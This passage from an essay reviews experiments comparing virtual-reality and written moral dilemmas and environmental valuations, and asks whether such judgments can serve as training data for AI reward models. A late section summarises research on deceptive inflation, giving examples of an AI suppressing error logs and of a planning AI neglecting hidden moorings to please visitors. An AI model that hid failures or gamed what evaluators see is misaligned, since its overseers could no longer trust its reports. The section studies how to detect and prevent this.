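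Several other groups have tested the footbridge dilemma both on paper and in virtual reality. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, 26 of them experiments, and is the source of the rates in the table below, except those in the first row.

| Footbridge experiment | Chose the sacrifice on paper | Pushed in virtual reality |
|---|---|---|
| Francis and colleagues, first experiment | 20% | 70% |
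| Francis and colleagues, second experiment | 10% | 63% |
| A 2017 experiment by Francis's group, with a robotic arm to push against | 41% | 54% |
| Terbeck and colleagues | 31% | 43% |
| A 2023 experiment by Maćkiewicz and colleagues | 18% | 53% |

Every comparison found a difference in the same direction, but its size ranged from 12 to 53 percentage points. Terbeck and colleagues had more participants than Francis and colleagues had in either experiment, and found one of the smallest differences. With roughly 50 people in each group, a 12-point difference could easily be due to chance.

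Pucci and Gagliardi conclude that people generally choose the sacrifice more often in virtual reality than in text, though the size of the difference varies widely between studies. One exception is a 2012 experiment by Navarrete and colleagues with 293 people, in which about 90% chose the sacrifice in a virtual lever dilemma, much as people had in earlier surveys. Pucci and Gagliardi's review is narrative, with no pooled estimate and no formal protocol for finding studies, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

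### Does the difference come from seeing or from acting?

In most of these experiments, people judged on paper but acted in virtual reality, so the results might come from the difference between judging and acting and have little to do with the pictures. Someone can believe that pushing one person to save five is wrong and still do it when the five are shouting for help.

Francis and colleagues partly dealt with this by also asking readers "Would you do it?" The gap remained, with 10% of readers saying yes and 70% of participants pushing in virtual reality. But this still compares what people say they would do with what they do. Separating the two explanations would require a group that watches the scene in a headset and only says whether pushing is acceptable. Patil, Francis, Niforatos and their colleagues had no such group.

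Unfortunately, that is the group most like the judges in the alignment proposal. A judge who visits the floating town would say whether it is better than the sea wall, and she wouldn't have to kill anyone to bring it about. The fact that 70% pushed a virtual man is therefore weak evidence about how she would respond.

Pucci and Gagliardi describe two 2019 experiments by Sütfeld and colleagues, with 85 and 93 people, about whom a driver should spare. The researchers separately varied whether people got text or a naturalistic scene and whether they used a headset or a desktop screen. Neither made much difference. People preferred to spare the young over the old and women over men in every format. This is the best evidence here that the medium alone has little effect on moral preferences. But a driver may already feel responsible whichever way she steers, so these dilemmas may not provoke the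 reluctance to act that the footbridge dilemma does.

The effect doesn't seem to require a surrounding scene, since Patil and colleagues found it on an ordinary monitor, but such a scene might strengthen it. In a 2011 pilot by Pan and Slater, also in the review, people had to decide whether to endanger one visitor to an art gallery to save five from a gunman. Of those who had to act, 89% chose to endanger the one when the scene was projected around them, compared with 67% on a desktop screen. Only 36 people took part in the virtual-reality experiment, so this is weak evidence.

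In a newer comparison by Liu and colleagues (2025), as reported by Pucci and Gagliardi, 60 participants chose the sacrifice 36% of the time in virtual reality and 18% in text, across lever and footbridge dilemmas. Giving people an extra mental task lowered the rate from 33% to 20%. If the headset only distracted people, we would therefore expect fewer sacrifices in virtual reality than in text.

### Why a vivid scene might lead to more sacrifices

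People sacrificed one person to save others more often in virtual reality than on paper, the opposite of what Patil and colleagues had predicted. Their prediction drew on Joshua Greene's theory that quick emotional reactions make people refuse to harm someone, while slower reasoning leads them to count lives. Because virtual reality is more emotionally arousing, they expected people to refuse more often there. Skin-conductance readings did show more arousal in the virtual dilemmas, even after accounting for arousal in matched scenes where people only had to choose between a person and some empty boxes.

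To explain this, Patil and colleagues drew on Fiery Cushman's theory that people attach feelings to outcomes as well as to acts. In a written dilemma, the act of killing stands out and the five deaths are only a number, while the virtual version shows five people standing on the track. The researchers found some support for this explanation in people's first choices. Only 3 of 33 people refused the sacrifice in their first virtual dilemma, compared with 10 in their first written one. Participants hadn't yet watched anyone die when they made these choices, so seeing a death can't have caused the difference.

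Maćkiewicz and colleagues tested the same idea more directly and found less support for it. In their second experiment, they made the harm from doing nothing easier to see and hear, which should have led more people to push, but the rate didn't change significantly. It also didn't matter whether people had to push the person or only make a gesture. So virtual reality seems to change choices in the footbridge dilemma, but researchers don't have a good explanation for why.

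### What else differs between the two versions

Readers fill in what a written dilemma leaves out. A reader may doubt that a man pushed in front of a trolley would stop it, even though the text says he will. If she cares only about the number of deaths, she should still push unless she thinks the chance of success is below 20%, because pushing kills one person for certain and saves five if it works. But if she is also reluctant to kill, moderate doubt could be enough to stop her. A simulation that makes the plan look workable might remove that doubt. Some of the difference between choices in virtual reality and on paper would then come from people's beliefs about the outcomes, which the experimenter meant to hold fixed.

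Patil and colleagues also gave people more time with the text than with the virtual scenes. People read the text at their own pace, taking 53 seconds on average, and then had 12 seconds to answer. In the virtual scenes, they had ten seconds from the start. The researchers doubt that this mattered, because people who chose the sacrifice took about as long in both media once the time taken in the matched control scenes was accounted for. Francis and colleagues gave both groups ten seconds to respond.

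Extreme time pressure can make choices in a simulator almost useless as evidence of what people prefer. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a 2020 driving experiment by Samuel and colleagues that gave 32 drivers two seconds to react. In one scenario, drivers could avoid five pedestrians by steering to an empty side, but only 62.5% managed to. Presumably few of the others wanted to run over five people, but a reward model fitted to those choices would represent more than a third of drivers as preferring five casualties to none.

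People may also treat the scene as a game. The philosopher Erick Ramirez, whose criticisms Pucci and Gagliardi summarise, points out that participants in these experiments had no reason to be where they were. Patil and colleagues' participants looked down on the tracks and went straight from one set of deaths to the next dilemma. In Francis and colleagues' version, a voice outside the scene suggested pushing, so participants may have felt less responsible for it. The physiological readings suggest that people took the dilemmas somewhat seriously, but games can also raise heart rates. Francis and colleagues found no link between gaming experience and pushing, though with a group of 20 they could only have detected a strong one.

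### Do choices in virtual reality predict real ones?

Researchers often defend virtual reality by arguing that choices made in it are closer than choices on paper to what people would really do. Testing this would require comparing virtual choices with real ones, which is difficult when the choice is whether to kill a person.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, used mice in place of human victims. They told 192 students at Ghent University, one at a time, that a very painful but nonlethal electric shock would hit a cage of five mice in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to a cage with one mouse. The machine gave no shocks, and the experimenters explained this immediately afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said whether they would press the button.

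Only 16% of the students in front of real mice left the five to be shocked, compared with 34% of the readers. Facing real mice therefore made people more likely to harm one to spare several, as virtual reality does. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for virtual reality, because the experiment had no virtual version. Bostyn and colleagues say that no research had yet confirmed that virtual reality gives different results because it is more lifelike, and the two shifts could have different causes.

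The students' ratings of ten written dilemmas predicted their answers about hypothetical mice but not their choices about real ones. The ratings did predict how much students doubted their real decision and how uncomfortable they felt about it.

Bostyn and colleagues now seem to have gone too far in concluding from that result that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. Only about 30 students refused to redirect the shock, so the experiment had limited power to detect a modest link. Many students also doubted the setup, and on average they were 55% sure that no shock would come.

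In a newer and larger study from Bostyn's group, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 people decided whether to let two people get a real, painful shock or give it to a third person instead. This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what people did. In Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), 301 people chose which of other participants' one-dollar bonuses a trolley would destroy. Their answers to ordinary written dilemmas four to five years earlier significantly predicted their choices.

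Written answers are therefore some guide to real choices, at least when the harm is small, and virtual reality would have to be a better guide to justify its cost. These experiments don't show whether it is. One result from *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* is a little discouraging. A headset is supposed to bring people closer to the victims, among other things, but how close participants were to the people who might be shocked had no significant effect on their choices.

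In the same study, about a third of people switched when they faced the decision a second time, mostly to spread the shocks more evenly. This is a problem for any method that collects one choice at a time. If a reward model treated the two choices as separate comparisons, the switch would look like inconsistency or indifference, even though the person may have been following a clear rule about fairness.

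### Virtual dilemmas as training data for AI

Niforatos and colleagues proposed using people's choices in virtual reality to train AI systems in ethical decision-making, though they did not train one themselves. They argue that AI will have to make such decisions, for example in self-driving cars, and can learn from human examples. But people rarely face dilemmas like the runaway trolley, so there are few real choices to learn from. Virtual reality could supply choices closer to real life than answers on paper. This proposal is narrower than having people judge whole futures, but it rests on the same hope that a simulation will bring out better evidence of what people value.

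The medium would matter much more in some dilemmas than in others. The Bradley-Terry formula converts the choice rates into differences in score between sacrificing one person and refusing to.

| Dilemma | Score difference from paper answers | Score difference from virtual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Lever, all five versions (Niforatos and colleagues) | +1.2 | +1.5 |
| Lever, child on the side track (Niforatos and colleagues) | −0.4 | 0 |
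| Footbridge (Francis and colleagues, "Would you do it?") | −2.2 | +0.8 |

An AI trained on the first row would favour pulling the lever whether it learned from choices made on paper or in virtual reality. In the footbridge dilemma, it would push only if it had learned from the choices made in virtual reality. The row for the child shows how much a few people can change the result in a small sample. On paper, 12 of the 30 participants sacrificed the child, and in virtual reality 15 did, so a difference of three people turned a preference for sparing the child into a tie.

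In a study by Niforatos and colleagues, people spared the child more often than the adults both on paper and in virtual reality. The figures don't support the claim in their abstract that virtual reality strengthened the tendency to spare the young. People sacrificed the child slightly more often in virtual reality than on paper, a difference small enough to be chance. Among men, the gap between the child and the adults was no longer statistically significant in virtual reality.

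Their second experiment produced a bigger change. Another 30 people took the role of an interrogator facing a man who had hidden bombs in public places. They could leave, imprison or kill him, or try to make him talk by psychological pressure, waterboarding, other physical torture or a mixture of methods. They made the choice on paper and in a virtual interrogation room with a loudly ticking clock, and went on to three related scenarios. Physical torture rose from about 4% of choices on paper to 15% in virtual reality, and mixed methods from about 2% to 18%. (The overall percentages in the paper are half as large, apparently because the researchers divided by the choices in both media together.)

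The largest difference came when the bomber had escaped from prison and planned another attack. About 70% of people chose physical torture or mixed methods in virtual reality, compared with 3% on paper. Niforatos and colleagues interpret this as a desire for retribution that virtual reality strengthened. They advise developers to detect such a bias and ideally remove it from the training data.

People may have had motives other than retribution. The interrogator's task was still to find the bombs, and someone who had failed to get the man to talk might have tried harsher methods for that reason. The researchers also admit that some people in virtual reality may have mixed methods just out of curiosity. Instruments laid out on a table are more tempting to try than options listed on paper. The outcomes also aren't fixed as they are in the trolley dilemmas, because torture might not work, and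 people may have judged its chances differently in virtual reality than on paper.

A developer would need to know which of these explanations was right before deciding what to remove. A choice to torture looks the same in the data whether the person wanted revenge, wanted to find the bombs or wanted to see what the game would do. Asking people for their reasons, as Terbeck and colleagues did, would help somewhat, though few people would probably admit to wanting revenge.

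The advice to remove retribution is also hard to reconcile with the argument for using virtual reality, which is that its choices are better training data because they are closer to what people would really do. By that argument, the data should include a lifelike desire for revenge. If developers should remove that desire because it is a bad guide to how an AI ought to act, then being lifelike isn't enough to make a choice good training data.

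## Do people value places, policies and hazards differently after a simulation?

Environmental economists ask what a changed coastline, street or fire policy would be worth to people before anyone has built or adopted it. This is closer to judging the floating town than the trolley experiments were, since those asked people what to do in an emergency. Several economists have tested whether people's answers change when they see a simulation instead of text, numbers or still pictures.

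A simulation could change what a judge believes, for example by showing her that the flats in the floating town are darker than she had pictured. It could make her more consistent, so that she gives the same verdict twice where someone reading a description would waver. Or it could change what she wants, so that she minds the damp more than a reader who knows the same facts. Only the last of these is a change in values. Most studies record choices but not the reasons for them, so we often have to infer which change occurred.

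### Beliefs about a wildfire

Fiore, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *Virtual experiments and environmental policy*, gave 45 students in Florida a virtual log cabin at the edge of a forest in Utah. Each student started with $80 and would lose $59 if the cabin burned. They could pay between $2 and $20 for more prescribed burning, which means controlled fires set to reduce the risk of a catastrophic one. The extra burning lowered the chance of losing the cabin from 29% to 6%, but nobody told the students those figures. They read about weather and fuel, and saw charts of how much of the forest burned in 48 simulated fires.

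Some students then moved freely through four simulated fires on a large flat screen. Others saw two still pictures, or a series of 52 pictures that followed two fires as they spread. Thirty students did two of these versions in turn. The researchers estimated the students' risk aversion from separate choices between gambles, then worked out what chances of fire would explain the prices they accepted.

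| | Chance of losing the cabin without extra burning | With extra burning |
|---|---|---|
| True figure | 29% | 6% |
| Belief after the simulation | 25% | 5% |
| Belief after 2 pictures | 49% | 19% |
| Belief after 52 pictures | 52% | 22% |

The simulation's effect was just significant without extra burning (p = 0.048) and not significant with it. These beliefs affect how much the policy seems worth. The policy actually cut the risk by 23 percentage points, so someone who cared only about expected value should have paid up to $13.57 (0.23 × $59). With the estimated beliefs, the same person would pay up to $11.80 after the simulation and $17.70 after the pictures. The students who used the simulation tended to offer less, and a difference in beliefs would explain this without any change in values.

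However, the method couldn't have detected a change in values. It assumes that students had the same attitude to risk in the fire task as in the gambles, so if the simulation had made them care less about the cabin, the estimates would have shown this as a lower chance of fire.

Fiore and colleagues attribute the more accurate beliefs to immersion, but the groups also saw different fires. The pictures paired no prescribed burning with a severe-weather fire that destroyed the cabin, and prescribed burning with a mild-weather fire that spared it. The simulation showed a high-risk and a low-risk fire under each policy. The pictures alone therefore gave students reason to overestimate how much the policy mattered, and a more balanced set of examples might have corrected them without a simulation.

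### What a landscape is worth

Researchers usually price a landscape with a choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between versions of a place that differ in a few features and in cost. In *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry*, Bateman, Day and colleagues (2009) ran one with 288 students at the University of East Anglia, using 274 hectares of low-lying Norfolk coast divided between a freshwater nature reserve, tidal mudflats and farmland. In each of 16 choices, students could keep the current mix or pay £1 to £30 more a year in water bills for a different one.

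All the students saw photographs and a map first. One group then read the area of each kind of land in hectares. Another watched a computer model of each landscape on an ordinary screen, flying over it along a fixed path, and a third group got both. (The researchers called this virtual reality, but it would now count as computer-generated video.)

A statistical model estimates how much weight people give to each feature, and dividing a feature's weight by the weight they give to money yields its price. In the group that read numbers, an extra hectare of reserve had a weight of 0.0069 and an extra pound on the bill had a weight of −0.0306, so the hectare was worth about £0.22.

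| Format | Value of gaining a hectare of reserve | Value of losing one | Variance of random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | £0.22 | £0.93 | 1.94 |
| Fly-through | £0.15 | £0.49 | 1.46 |
| Both | £0.14 | £0.53 | 1.20 |

The fly-through roughly halved the value people put on a loss but had no significant effect on the value they put on a gain. Bateman and colleagues think people find hectares hard to evaluate and fall back on loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than they would welcome an equal gain. Seeing the land would then make them rely less on this rule of thumb.

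The gap between losses and gains shrank from £0.71 after the numbers to £0.35 after the fly-through, but the ratio changed much less. People valued a lost hectare 4.2 times as much as a gained one after the numbers, and 3.4 times as much after the fly-through. Perhaps each hectare seemed less important from the air. The researchers suggest that a change that sounds large in hectares may look less substantial on screen. If so, the fly-through changed people's beliefs about how much land was at stake, but it isn't obvious that it made them more accurate, since a hectare of marsh looks much smaller from a helicopter than it does to someone walking across it.

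People who got both the numbers and the fly-through valued the reserve almost exactly as much as people who saw only the fly-through, and less than people who saw only the numbers. This gives designers some reason to doubt that adding a page of figures will balance a simulation.

### When the ranking reverses

*Can immersive virtual reality increase respondents' certainty in discrete choice experiments?* (Mokas, Lizin and colleagues, 2021) compared text, video and a virtual reality headset. In the study, 180 people in Belgium, 60 per format, each made 12 choices between plans for greening a typical Flemish street, paid for by a monthly tax. The table shows how much they would pay per month for each feature, compared with a street that had a few low-canopy trees and a few planters on one side.

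| Feature | Text | Video | Headset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many low-canopy trees | €10.69 | €6.51 | €5.57 |
| Many high-canopy trees | €3.70 | €6.55 | €9.90 |
| Few high-canopy trees | €2.64 | €7.07 | €7.39 |
| Many planters | €1.38 | €3.25 | €3.35 |
| Greenery on both sides | €12.70 | €11.45 | €15.87 |

People who read about the street preferred many low-canopy trees to many high-canopy ones, while people who saw it in a headset preferred many high-canopy trees. An AI trained on the readers' choices could therefore recommend different plantings from one trained on the headset users' choices. Video and headset choices differed significantly on only one feature, many high-canopy trees, so most of the change came from seeing the street rather than from using a headset.

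This looks more like a change in values than anything in the wildfire study, but beliefs may still explain part of it. Someone who reads "high canopy" has to imagine the tree, while the simulation shows one. Mokas and colleagues acknowledge that people may have responded to how attractive the modelled trees looked. Nicer low-canopy trees might have changed the ranking again. A researcher could test this by showing readers a photograph of each kind of tree and seeing how much of the reversal remained.

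Seawalls are a harder case because people seldom see much of what makes them valuable. In *Using virtual environments to improve the realism of choice experiments*, Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh (2016) surveyed 1,062 people online about eroding beaches in New Zealand. Respondents ranked six plans for each of three beaches. Each plan combined a choice about new houses on the headland with one of three responses to erosion: doing nothing, building a seawall, or removing the front row of properties and restoring the dunes. Everyone got text and small pictures, and one group could also play 30-second video tours.

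The video group would pay roughly nothing for a seawall, while the others would pay about NZ$46 a year per household. The video group would pay more for the longest restored dune, at NZ$134 compared with NZ$107. The groups did not differ significantly over houses on the headland. Even the seawall result is shaky, because it comes from comparing simulated values from two fitted models. When the researchers put all the respondents into one model, the videos had no significant effect on how people valued a seawall.

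Matthews and colleagues ask whether videos might change people's preferences instead of measuring them more accurately. They think a fair representation should improve accuracy because people make fewer wrong assumptions. Mokas and colleagues defend their use of a headset in much the same way. The argument is persuasive for trees, where the survey was about appearance. It is weaker for a seawall, because a short walk along the beach shows the concrete but not the storm the wall is meant to stop.

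### Do people choose more consistently?

Economists measure consistency by adding one number to the Bradley-Terry formula that reward models use:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(v_A − v_B)))

Here v_A and v_B are the values a person gives the two options, and λ (lambda), the scale, is higher when random error is smaller. Matthews and colleagues estimated a scale of 1.3 for the group that saw videos, with the scale for the group without videos set at 1. Even if both groups valued the options identically, people with videos would choose the better of two options about 79% of the time when people without videos chose it 73% of the time.

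A reward model trained on these choices would learn only λ multiplied by the difference in value. It would score the better option 1.0 points ahead in the group without videos and 1.3 ahead in the video group, as though the video group cared more about the difference. Economists avoid this problem by dividing by the weight of money, which cancels λ. An ordinary reward model has no price to divide by, so if a developer pooled judgments from both media, the medium with steadier answers would have more influence.

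The videos also made people less likely to favour whichever plan appeared on the left, which is probably a real improvement because the order was random. They did not significantly reduce people's stated uncertainty (22% were unsure of their choices with the videos, against 26% without) or their attachment to the current situation. The videos' effects are perhaps surprising, because people with access to them watched for an average of only 73 seconds and nearly a fifth watched none.

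Bateman and colleagues also found less random error with the fly-through, and the least when people had the numbers too. Mokas and colleagues report the same for video and headset, but their published figures don't clearly support this. With text set at 1, they estimated a scale of 1.01 for video and 1.32 for the headset, and neither is clearly different from 1. They appear to have tested whether these figures differ from zero instead. People with headsets did rate their certainty higher than readers did, by 0.35 points out of ten.

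However, Mokas and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Shr and colleagues in which pictures made answers more random than text did, and a 2005 study by Orzechowski and colleagues that found no important differences between verbal and multimedia formats. In *The utilization of immersive virtual environments for the investigation of environmental preferences*, Birenboim, Dijst and Ettema found that people felt more present in an immersive environment than with still images. But when people repeated the immersive experiment, their answers agreed relatively poorly with their first ones. The researchers suggest that the novelty of the equipment had distracted people in the first round. A judge's answers from her first session in a headset may therefore be unreliable.

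Visual formats probably make choices somewhat more consistent when the question is about how a place looks, but there is less reason to expect this when a future's most important features are invisible. As in the gambling experiments, more consistent choices aren't necessarily better informed.

### Preparing for a flood

Hazard simulations, by contrast, are often meant to persuade people to prepare. PreventionWeb's *VR for flood risk communication* (2026), for example, presents a French project as a way to make rare floods easier to visualise. Mol, Botzen and Blasch (2022), in *After the virtual flood*, tested whether experiencing a simulated flood affects what people spend on protection.

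In a laboratory in Amsterdam, 108 participants wearing headsets stacked sixteen sandbags outside a house, stood in the dry living room while rubbish bins floated past the window, and then explored the neighbours' flooded home by torchlight. Afterwards they played an investment game in which they owned a house for 25 years, with a 1% chance of flooding each year, and could pay to reduce the damage. One participant, picked at random, received between €150 and €650 depending on how the game went.

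People who had been through the virtual flood invested significantly more than a control group of 276 who played the game online. Four weeks later, 78 of them played again and invested somewhat less, but the drop wasn't significant. With so few people, a moderate decline would have been hard to detect.

The game gave both groups the same odds, so the virtual flood may have changed how much people minded the damage. It may also have changed their beliefs about protection, since they had just seen sandbags keep one house dry while the house next door flooded. The simulation gave them a reason to invest as well as an experience of flooding, and the control group got neither. The study therefore compares a simulation with no simulation, and a good leaflet might have had a similar effect. The groups also played in different places, and the researchers excluded from the laboratory anyone who wore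 glasses or had a high risk of simulator sickness.

Mol and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by Jansen and colleagues that compared a virtual kitchen fire with written fire-safety instructions. The virtual fire led to more preventive behaviour, measured partly by whether people spent their participation fee on a fire blanket. A simulation can therefore move people to act more than text does, at least when its message is that they should act.

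For someone judging a future, however, more preparation isn't always better. Everyone in the Amsterdam study saw a flood, although the chance of one over 25 years was only about 22%. If every judge of the floating town saw the storm, they might reject the town more often, even when given the correct odds. That could overcorrect for the storms that a few random runs miss.

### Seeing through someone else's eyes

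Simulation can also put a judge in another person's position, for example by letting a visitor experience the floating town as a resident. *Building long-term empathy* (Herrera, Bailenson and colleagues, 2018) tested this with *Becoming Homeless*, a seven-minute virtual-reality experience that begins with an eviction notice. Its two studies each lasted two months and together included more than 560 people aged 15 to 88, according to Stanford News (2018).

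In the second study, people took the perspective of a homeless person in virtual reality, on a desktop computer or by a traditional method without the technology. A control group received only facts about homelessness. The perspective-taking groups all reported more empathy than the control group, and the medium made no difference. A written account from a resident's point of view might therefore produce much of the sympathy that a designer wants from a headset.

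More people signed a petition for affordable housing after the virtual-reality version (85%) than after a two-dimensional version (66%), Inverse reports. This is some of the better evidence that a simulation can change what people want, because the two-dimensional version also asked people to take a homeless person's perspective. But people may have signed after the virtual eviction because they cared more about homeless people, or because they were more convinced that cheaper housing would help them.

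It is also unclear whether the extra signatures reflect better judgment, because the experience follows the person who needs housing, not a taxpayer or a neighbour who objects to the building. Similarly, a simulation of the floating town could win votes for the town if it took the viewpoint of a family the sea had forced from its home, or against it if it took that of a fisherman who had lost his harbour.

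### Would people act on what they say?

The studies of moral dilemmas did not settle whether simulated choices predict real ones better than written answers do, and valuation studies also provide little evidence. *An assessment of the ecological validity of immersive videos* (2020) found that researchers had not sufficiently tested whether choices made with images, videos and virtual reality match choices made in real settings.

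One way to test this is to compare hypothetical choices with binding ones, where people have to pay. People often say they would pay more than they actually pay, which economists call hypothetical bias. Bazzani (2021), in *On the Use of Virtual Reality in Mitigating Hypothetical Bias*, measured this bias in an experiment on a new product label, using text, pictures and virtual reality. The bias was smallest in virtual reality, but not significantly smaller than in the other formats.

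Virtual reality did significantly reduce the bias among people who felt little discomfort in the simulator. This result needs some caution, because people who tolerate a headset well may differ from others in other ways, such as age or experience with games. A developer who kept only judges who felt comfortable in the simulator might get answers closer to real choices, but the AI would learn the values of a narrower group.

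## What does each medium leave out of a future?

A page of text or an hour in a headset can show only a small part of thirty years of life in a town of 40,000 people, and the two show different parts. These omissions matter for training an AI because a judge can't prefer one future to another if they look the same to her.

### What the judge observes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They studied AI systems whose work people see only in part, for example through a log file, but the same mathematics applies to a written description or a simulation of a future.

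Let s be a whole course of events, and let the observation function O map s to what the judge observes of it. For a written description, O(s) is a few hundred words, and for a headset visit it is an hour of sights and sounds. Many courses of events give the same O(s). For example, a visitor sees the same calm harbour whether the moorings are sound or rusting through below the waterline.

The judge fills in the rest from her beliefs. Let B(s | o) be the probability she gives to s after observing o, and let G(s) be how much she would value s if she knew all of it. The value she gives to the observation is then

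V(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

where the sum runs over all possible courses of events. Her choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with V(o) in place of the scores. If two futures give her the same observation, they get the same value, and collecting more comparisons won't separate them. Real people don't average this neatly, but Lang and colleagues expect the practical problems to be at least as bad as the ones in their model.

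### How training can reward a hidden fault

A developer who forgets the observation function treats V as G, so the AI learns to make things look good. Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that installs software while the judge sees only the log.

The AI installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install a second program worth another 10 points. The attempt works half the time. A failure subtracts 5 points, or 6 if the AI suppresses the error message, because the judge dislikes hidden failures. If the log shows only the driver, she thinks it equally likely that the AI stopped there (a total of 1) and that it failed and hid the failure (a total of −5), so she values that log at −2.

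| What the AI does after installing the driver | Real average value | Average value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries the second program and leaves errors in the log | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries the second program and suppresses errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on her feedback favours suppressing errors, even though leaving them in the log is actually better. It would stop favouring suppression only if she thought a hidden failure was more than five times as likely as an innocent stop.

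Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They define the overestimation error as the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the real one, or zero if it doesn't. An AI shows deceptive inflation, relative to another way of behaving, if its average overestimation error and its average apparent value are both higher. The definition doesn't require intent.

The opposite problem is overjustification, in which an AI reduces the judge's underestimation error but also reduces the real value of the outcome. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends her whole weekly meeting proving that she worked hard last week, which leaves no time to plan the next one. In their second software example, a successful installation normally leaves the log empty, but the AI can produce a long log that the judge would rather not read. Suppose success is worth 5 points, or 4 with the long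 log, failure is worth -1, and each is equally likely. If the judge thinks an empty log means success only 10% of the time, the AI learns to produce the long log, even though this lowers the real average value of an attempt from 2 points to 1.5. If she thinks an empty log means success 90% of the time, the AI learns not to attempt the installation, because she values an empty log at 4.5 points on average.

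They proved that these are the only two ways to go wrong in their model. Suppose the same events always produce the same observation, and training on apparent value picks an AI that isn't truly the best. Compared with a truly optimal AI, the chosen one must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

An AI that plans floating towns and learns from headset visits would have similar incentives. It could spend more on keeping walls dry in the flats that visitors see and less on the moorings. If visitors tended to suspect neglect, it could also pay inspectors in bright jackets to walk along the quay all day, even though they would be more useful checking the moorings underwater.

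### When feedback can still reveal what people value

One remedy is to model what the judge believed. A developer who knows that the judge took a silent log for a success can attribute her approval to the success she believed had happened. Lang and colleagues asked how much her feedback would reveal if the developer knew her beliefs exactly and had unlimited comparisons.

It would reveal everything except differences that cancel out in her beliefs. When the second program installs correctly in the first example, the log is the same whether or not the AI had suppressed errors. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, her feedback determines only the average of their values, which is 11. Values of 11 and 11 fit the feedback, but so do 1 and 21, and an AI that learned the second pair would always suppress errors.

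In general, G + G′ fits the feedback as well as G does if

Σ B(s | o) × G′(s) = 0 for every observation o

and if G′, like G, comes from adding up scores for single moments. (Adding a constant to every value also changes nothing, as with any Bradley-Terry scores.) Lang and colleagues call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity. It disappears when the only G′ that qualifies is zero everywhere.

This is certain to happen if the judge sees everything, but it can happen even when she doesn't. In the example with the silent log, stopping early and succeeding quietly look the same. But the developer can learn from other logs what each step is worth, use that to work out the value of stopping, subtract its share from the average, and find the value of a quiet success.

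Lang and colleagues tried this with computer-simulated judges in four cases where ordinary training had picked the wrong behaviour. Modelling the judge's beliefs led to the right behaviour in three, once by luck. They also proved that small errors about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the result, provided there is no ambiguity.

It is hard to imagine anyone having a probability for every way that thirty years could go. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw. To value an outcome, they multiply the strength of each feature by how much the judge cares about it, then add up the results. The judge's feedback depends on the strengths she believes the features have. In their example, people in 2017 judged a simulated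 robot hand from video. Some approved when the hand was only in front of a ball, because the hand seemed to be holding it. Someone who knew about this mistake could still learn from their approval that they wanted the hand to hold the ball.

In another of their examples, a person reviews four pieces of code and misses the security flaw in one of them. Her feedback then fits a reward model that favours security flaws as well as one that penalises them. If she reviews a fifth piece and spots the flaw in it, the ambiguity disappears, even though she still misses the first flaw. The feedback is sufficient whenever every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the judge believed she was seeing. This condition requires her to notice each possible bad feature at least some of the time.

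Lang and Forré mention simulations as one kind of observation a judge could have, so their condition is useful advice for a designer. Visitors need to find the rust in only some of the towns with bad moorings, but the developer needs to know which ones, and that is difficult. Lang and Forré suggest representing the judge's beliefs with a large AI model, for example by giving it only what she saw, prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version. They had not tested any of this.

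I would also expect trouble from the assumption that values add up.

A resident's contentment might be worth a lot if she is free and much less if someone has deceived her. A sum over separate features can't represent this unless "contented and free" is one of the features. Lang and Forré leave models without this restriction to future work.

### Text and simulation, item by item

The page and the headset visit have different observation functions, so they hide different things.

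| Part of the future | One page of text | One-hour headset visit |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | stated, if the author knows them | one outcome |
| Number of people affected | a total | the people the visitor happens to meet |
| Duration | centuries in a sentence | an hour, or scenes that someone selected |
| Causes | the author's explanation | the order of events |
| Alternatives not taken | a list, if the author includes one | nothing, unless the visitor runs them too |
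| Rights and institutions | the rule itself | only what happens when someone uses or breaks it |
| Inner lives of others | the author's claim | faces, voices and behaviour |
| Bodily and social detail | a few selected facts | a great deal, much of it guessed |
| Things no one thought to mention | missing | present if the simulator computes them, otherwise missing or invented |

Most visitors would miss the rare disasters in the first row, and they could miss rare kinds of people just as easily. If 800 of the 40,000 residents are miserable, a visitor who meets 40 residents at random has a 45% chance of meeting none of the 800. A real visitor is probably even more likely to miss them, because miserable people may not spend much time on the promenade.

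Simulations can now run for longer than the few minutes Genie 4 allows. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (2026) presents a system that ran for over an hour without losing quality. But an hour is only about one part in 263,000 of thirty years. The designer can instead show short scenes from across the whole period, but then someone has to choose the scenes, just as a writer chooses what to describe.

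A judge who sees only part of a future also guesses how it continues. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One short path costs 1 point and the other costs 2, and neither reaches the treasure before the clip ends. If the judge counted only what she saw, she would prefer the cheaper path. But she may well prefer the dearer one because she thinks the cheaper one leads to a dead end. Marklund and Van Roy therefore model her score for a clip as

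r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

where each r is the value of one moment (a state s and an action a), and V(s_T) is what she expects to follow from the final state. Fitting r and V separately keeps her goals apart from her predictions. The method can recover her goals even when her predictions are wrong.

This could help with the floating town, where a visitor who leaves during a lively market may expect lively decades. But the mathematical guarantee assumes that she thinks the events in a clip have only a temporary effect on what follows. That assumption is a poor fit for permanent changes, such as a storm that drives everyone out for good, and these are among the most important things to judge about a future. She could learn from a written description that nobody will return.

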